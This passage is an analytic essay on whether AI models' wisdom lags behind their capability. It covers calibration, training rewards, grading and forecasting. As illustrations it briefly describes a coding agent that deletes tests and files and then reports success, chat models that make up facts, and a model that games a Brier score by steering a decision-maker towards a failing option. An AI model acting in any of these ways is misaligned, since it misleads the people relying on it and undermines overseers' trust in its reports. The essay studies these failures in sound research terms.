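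Calibration covers only part of the list of six metacognitive skills given by Johnson and colleagues. In one example, Daphne, a leading cardiologist, consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Good calibration would let her recognise that she is only 60% sure of her diagnosis, but she would still have to work out who could help, whether his knowledge applies to this patient, and when to give up her own view.

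| Skill | What it involves | What calibration can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Awareness of what one does and doesn't know | Confidence in a given answer, but not whether the question is a good one |
| Scenario flexibility | Considering different ways a situation could unfold | Probabilities for scenarios that someone has already listed |
| Context adaptability | Seeing how a situation resembles or differs from others | Only indirectly, through calibration on unfamiliar questions |
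| Epistemic deference | Willingness to defer to others' expertise | One's own reliability, but not the other person's |
| Perspective seeking | Drawing on several points of view | Nothing |
| Viewpoint balancing | Recognising and reconciling competing interests | Nothing |

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is much easier to study than wisdom. Researchers have well-developed methods for separating how well a model does a task from how well it judges its own performance. But these methods need narrow tasks with clear criteria for accuracy. Most psychological accounts of wisdom also include concern for other people and the common good, which a model could lack no matter how well it monitored itself.

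Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, instead defines intelligence as pursuing a given goal and wisdom as questioning whether to pursue it at all. In one of his examples, a coding agent told to clean up a repository deletes the tests and some inconvenient files, then reports success. Checking the agent's calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because it might have been 95% confident that the deletions would make the repository tidier, and it might have been right. Chang wants a system to settle explicitly, before it acts, how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo.

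### Calibrated probabilities and humble speech

Intellectual humility is the skill closest to calibration, but DeVilling's preprint *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the two are different. A model that has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated on them. But if every response reads "The answer is X", a user who takes the responses at face value will be misled 15 times. DeVilling suggests matching wording to confidence, with plain statements above 90%, a qualification between 60% and 80%, and an open admission of doubt below 60%.

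This is a good objection to measuring only output probabilities, but it doesn't separate humility from calibration in general, because verbalized confidence can be calibrated too. If users read a flat statement as complete certainty, the model's words are overconfident by 30 percentage points, and an ECE computed from those words would show it. The wording that DeVilling recommends is a rough form of calibrated verbalized confidence. A model could adopt it and still lack most of the skills in the table. For example, it might admit doubt about Daphne's patient without looking for anyone who knew more.

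DeVilling attributes the flat, confident style to RLHF, arguing that raters prefer complete, polished answers to hedged ones. His evidence includes conversations in which a chat model makes up the time in Tokyo or describes a software library that doesn't exist. These examples can't show which training stage is responsible, since a base model can also state a guessed birthday as fact. The shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit* is better evidence that a reward for approval can widen the gap between what a model represents and what it claims.

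### From damaged calibration to missing wisdom

An optimist might extend the incentive hypothesis to wisdom and conclude that it lags behind capability only because of current training objectives. That conclusion needs at least five premises:

1. Models' wisdom lags behind their capability.
2. Training rewards can damage calibration, and different rewards can prevent the damage.
3. Wisdom responds to rewards in much the same way as calibration does.
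4. Models could learn to be wise if their training rewarded it.
5. Developers could build a reward for wisdom.

It isn't certain that wisdom lags behind capability. Johnson and colleagues assume it does, and point out that models hallucinate instead of admitting ignorance and have a poor grasp of their own capabilities. These faults show that models aren't very wise, but not that their wisdom has improved more slowly than their capability. No published study seems to track wise reasoning, in the sense used here, across model sizes or training stages.

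The nearest result comes from *ArgBench* (2026), which tests language models on analysing and producing arguments. Larger models generally did better: scores for assessing perspectives rose by 0.033 to 0.078 with model size, and scores for argument reasoning rose by 0.066 to 0.148 when the number of parameters at least quadrupled. *ArgBench* doesn't measure wisdom, since someone can analyse arguments well and still make foolish decisions. But its results give no sign that the skills wisdom draws on get worse with scale.

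Chang argues that scaling won't make models wise, because they are far more capable than they were three years ago and still flatter users, hallucinate and use tools unsafely. But a fault can persist while becoming much rarer, as wrong answers have among the top models on AA-Omniscience. Developers also kept rewarding human approval and correct answers as they scaled their models, so any fault that persisted would fit the incentive hypothesis as well as the lag hypothesis.

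Chang also relies on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If the thesis is true, a highly capable system could be unwise, but it doesn't follow that training usually produces capability without wisdom. Chang allows that a model trained on human deliberation may pick up patterns of reasoning that look wise, though he doubts they would hold up in unfamiliar situations.

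The premise about calibration has good experimental support, at least for answers that a program can check. The clearest example is Finlay and colleagues' comparison of two rewards used to train the same starting model.

The argument is much weaker for wisdom than for calibration. Even the four dispositions that researchers can measure don't all respond to training in the same way. In Tülu 3 8B, for example, DPO improved abstention but made confident errors more common. If a training stage can improve one disposition and worsen a closely related one, we can infer little about its effect on viewpoint balancing from its effect on calibration. Some skills may even conflict, since training a model to hold firm against mistaken objections could make it less willing to defer to a real expert.

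Also, no result like the one linking log loss to calibration implies that next-token prediction produces wisdom. Anyone who claims that training rewards reduce wisdom therefore has to show first that base models have some.

### Is wisdom already in the text?

Pretrained language models may have learned some wisdom from their training text, because human writing contains a lot of good advice and careful reflection. On this view, developers only need to elicit it.

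In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a related case for philosophical competence. Evolution didn't select people for true philosophical beliefs, but it gave them a general ability to reason that led to some. Training for general intelligence might do the same for AI systems, which also pick up many human intuitions from text, such as the belief that pointless suffering is bad. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but he isn't confident that this would happen by default. Better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent with one another, which would leave it wrong if it started from the wrong intuitions.

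Prompting offers some evidence for the latent view. Johnson and colleagues cite work in which a model, when asked whether it could be wrong, brought up evidence of errors and biases that its first answer had left out. The question didn't change the model's weights, so the model must already have been able to produce that evidence. But the training text contains foolish advice as well as wise advice, and a good predictor will produce whichever suits the context, as it does with imitative falsehoods. Someone still has to find the prompt or training that brings out the better advice, and recognise it as better.

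Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that no amount of training would give current models human-level metacognition. A language model writes one token at a time, and within each step no information flows from its later layers back to its earlier ones, which may make it hard for the model to reflect on its own reasoning. But each token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a model can write down a doubt and then act on it. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' stated confidence became better calibrated as they reasoned, so the architecture doesn't rule out this kind of self-correction.

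A less drastic worry is that the usual loss or reward scores a model's output, which can please a judge for the wrong reasons. A model might learn to imitate wise people's decisions without learning how they reach them, and then fail on a new kind of problem. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the model for both a strategy and a response, and rewarding it only when both are right. In Daphne's case, the model would have to recognise that it should consult a colleague and then do so sensibly. This would address the worry, but it requires a grader who knows which strategy is right.

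### Who can grade a wise answer?

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, such as whether a trivia answer was right, and a suitable one can be hard to find. In another of Johnson and colleagues' examples, Willa's children are arguing about money, and she advises them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship. In ten years she could check whether they still speak to each other, but that wouldn't settle whether the relationship was worth the money, and she would never see what would have happened if they hadn't compromised.

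Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, they can test predictions against data or check a proof. Conceptual research allows none of these checks, so people have to evaluate it by thinking about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress. Carlsmith is writing about research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, but many problems that call for wisdom also lack a test or a proof.

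The best argument that wisdom inherently lags behind capability is that the same training methods will produce faster progress where feedback is plentiful and undisputed, whatever developers prefer. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agrees that AI capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

Human judges could replace an answer key. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving models detailed social dilemmas and having experts score their reflections against set criteria. Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the judges make. Suppose 101 judges each compare a wise piece of advice with a foolish one, and each independently has a 55% chance of preferring the wise one. The majority will prefer it about 84% of the time, and adding judges would raise that figure. If a shared bias lowers each judge's chance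 to 45%, the majority will prefer the wise advice only about 16% of the time, and adding judges would lower that figure further.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about tasks of this second kind, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of its examples is deciding how to measure a property such as alignment, since nobody can safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AIs doing research on such tasks could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of a system's safety, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone.

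Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, arguing that good philosophy is usually easier to recognise than to write. Philosophers could then grade AI systems somewhat better at philosophy than they are, those systems could grade the next generation, and so on. The premise is plausible for work by people who were trying to get things right. It is less plausible for the output of a model rewarded in training for convincing the grader, since Wen and colleagues found that such training made wrong answers more persuasive.

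### What developers could grade but mostly don't

Some parts of wisdom are easier to assess. A grader can check whether a model asked for missing information, mentioned the people a decision would affect, or noticed that an action was irreversible. For Chang's coding agent, a developer could build practice repositories containing files that the agent shouldn't delete, and penalise it for deleting them. OpenAI's test with a second target in hacking exercises has a similar design. Many developers don't even publish figures for calibration. To the extent that they neglect rewards for these parts of wisdom, wisdom lags because they reward what is easiest to grade.

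A lack of clear definitions may be as much to blame as a lack of effort. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis considers the lack of definitions the main obstacle to automating philosophy or wisdom. He proposes defining wisdom as a set of higher-level rules of thumb for predicting what would happen in the real world if someone relied on a given way of planning or reasoning. If this definition works, graders could test part of wisdom by comparing those predictions with what happened. Such a test would cover only some of the skills in the table, since predicting a policy's results doesn't settle whose interests should count for more. Ruthenis expects advanced AI systems to be wise.

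Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about philosophy and AI safety, thinks many of the philosophical problems relevant to AI safety aren't legible to most non-philosophers. If he is right, developers may fail to reward good judgment on these problems because they don't notice them, even if a suitable grader exists.

### Forecasting as an intermediate case

Forecasting real events falls somewhere between trivia and moral advice. A forecaster has to weigh conflicting evidence without being able to look up the answer, but events eventually settle the question. Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such forecasts. Developers don't always have to wait for the outcome, because they can ask about events that have already happened but postdate the model's training text.

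A Brier score rewards honest probabilities, as it does in RLCR, but the feedback is noisy. Suppose events of a certain type happen 60% of the time, and one model forecasts 60% while another forecasts 70%. When the event happens, the squared error is 0.16 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for the 70% forecast. When it doesn't, the errors are 0.36 and 0.49. On average the 60% forecast is better by only 0.01, while the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of about 0.1. It takes roughly 380 independent questions before the average lead is twice its standard error. Sport and monthly economic statistics supply that many questions, but financial crises and wars between major powers don't. Forecasts about the same crisis also tend to be right or wrong together, so they aren't independent.

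Long-range forecasts are harder to train because developers must wait longer for the outcomes, and more computing power doesn't shorten the wait. If a model's training text ends in January and developers train it on forecasts in October, they can use only forecasts of up to nine months. They could use longer forecasts if they started from a model with older training text, but that model would have less information about the present.

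Scoring advice is harder still, because advice affects what happens. Suppose option A would succeed 60% of the time and option B 5% of the time. A decision-maker takes whichever option the model rates higher, and the developers can score only the forecast for that option. If the model forecasts honestly, the decision-maker takes A, and the model's average squared error, or Brier score, is 0.24. If the model instead claims that A has no chance but accurately gives B 5%, the decision-maker takes B, and the average squared error falls to 0.0475. The model therefore gets a better score by steering people towards the option that will almost certainly fail.

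Adding a point for success, as RLCR does for a correct answer, removes this incentive. Honest forecasts that lead to A now earn 0.36 on average, while steering the decision-maker to B earns 0.0025. But someone has to define success. In Willa's family, it could mean dividing the money fairly or having children who stay close, and those values have no common scale. Forecasting can therefore train a model to consider different scenarios and admit uncertainty about them, but the people who write the reward still have to balance the competing interests.

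### Would good judgment transfer to uncheckable questions?

A reward for wisdom might be unnecessary if good habits of reasoning carried over from questions whose answers people can check to questions whose answers they can't. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman that relies on this. Developers would train several very capable AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, which might give different weight to intuition or simplicity. They would find out which rules worked best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the AIs that followed the best rules philosophical questions.

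Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the risk that philosophy may require different methods. Scores on checkable questions also could not separate two sets of rules that differed only in how they treat moral intuitions. Both sets would give the same forecasts and proofs, even if they led to opposite moral conclusions. The plan would therefore work best for errors that affect all subjects, such as overconfidence or ignoring contrary evidence.

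Existing results suggest that calibration training has limited effect on other subjects, even when every question has an answer. After RLCR training on mathematics, Finlay and colleagues' 30B model was still badly calibrated on obscure facts.

Carlsmith proposes studying directly how models generalise from tasks that people can evaluate well to tasks that they can't. For example, researchers could reward a model only on easy problems, then test it on hard ones whose answers were withheld from training. If models repeatedly passed such tests, it would be more reasonable to trust them on questions that nobody can grade, though this would still be an extrapolation. Carlsmith expects AI systems that are good at empirical research to help improve these methods, so progress on work that people can check could eventually speed up conceptual work.

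### If no feasible reward exists

Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether the wisdom of frontier AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If nobody can build a reward for wisdom, it may seem not to matter whether the lag is inherent or results from current training objectives, since the gap would remain either way.

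For wisdom, the claim about objectives is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a better objective would have worked, even if nobody knows what it is. Testing the claim requires specifying an objective and a skill it should improve, as RLCR did for stated confidence. The lack of a reward for wisdom today is weak evidence that none is feasible. RLCR's reward uses the Brier score, which dates from 1950, long before anyone used it to train a language model to state its confidence.

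"By nature" is also ambiguous. It could mean that models can't learn wisdom, in which case even a perfect grader wouldn't help and developers would need a different architecture. Or it could mean that models get too little feedback from the world, though they may be able to learn wisdom. Developers can improve checkable skills as fast as they can add computing power and problems, but feedback on long-term decisions comes only as events unfold and people argue about them. On the second reading, the size of the gap depends on how fast capability advances, so slowing that advance would narrow the gap without any new reward.

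This is close to Dai's case for pausing AI development. A pause would give people time to work on the philosophical competence of AI systems and on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he remarks on how few people are working on metaphilosophy at such a late stage. Even a feasible reward for wisdom might go undiscovered for a long time because hardly anyone is looking for it.
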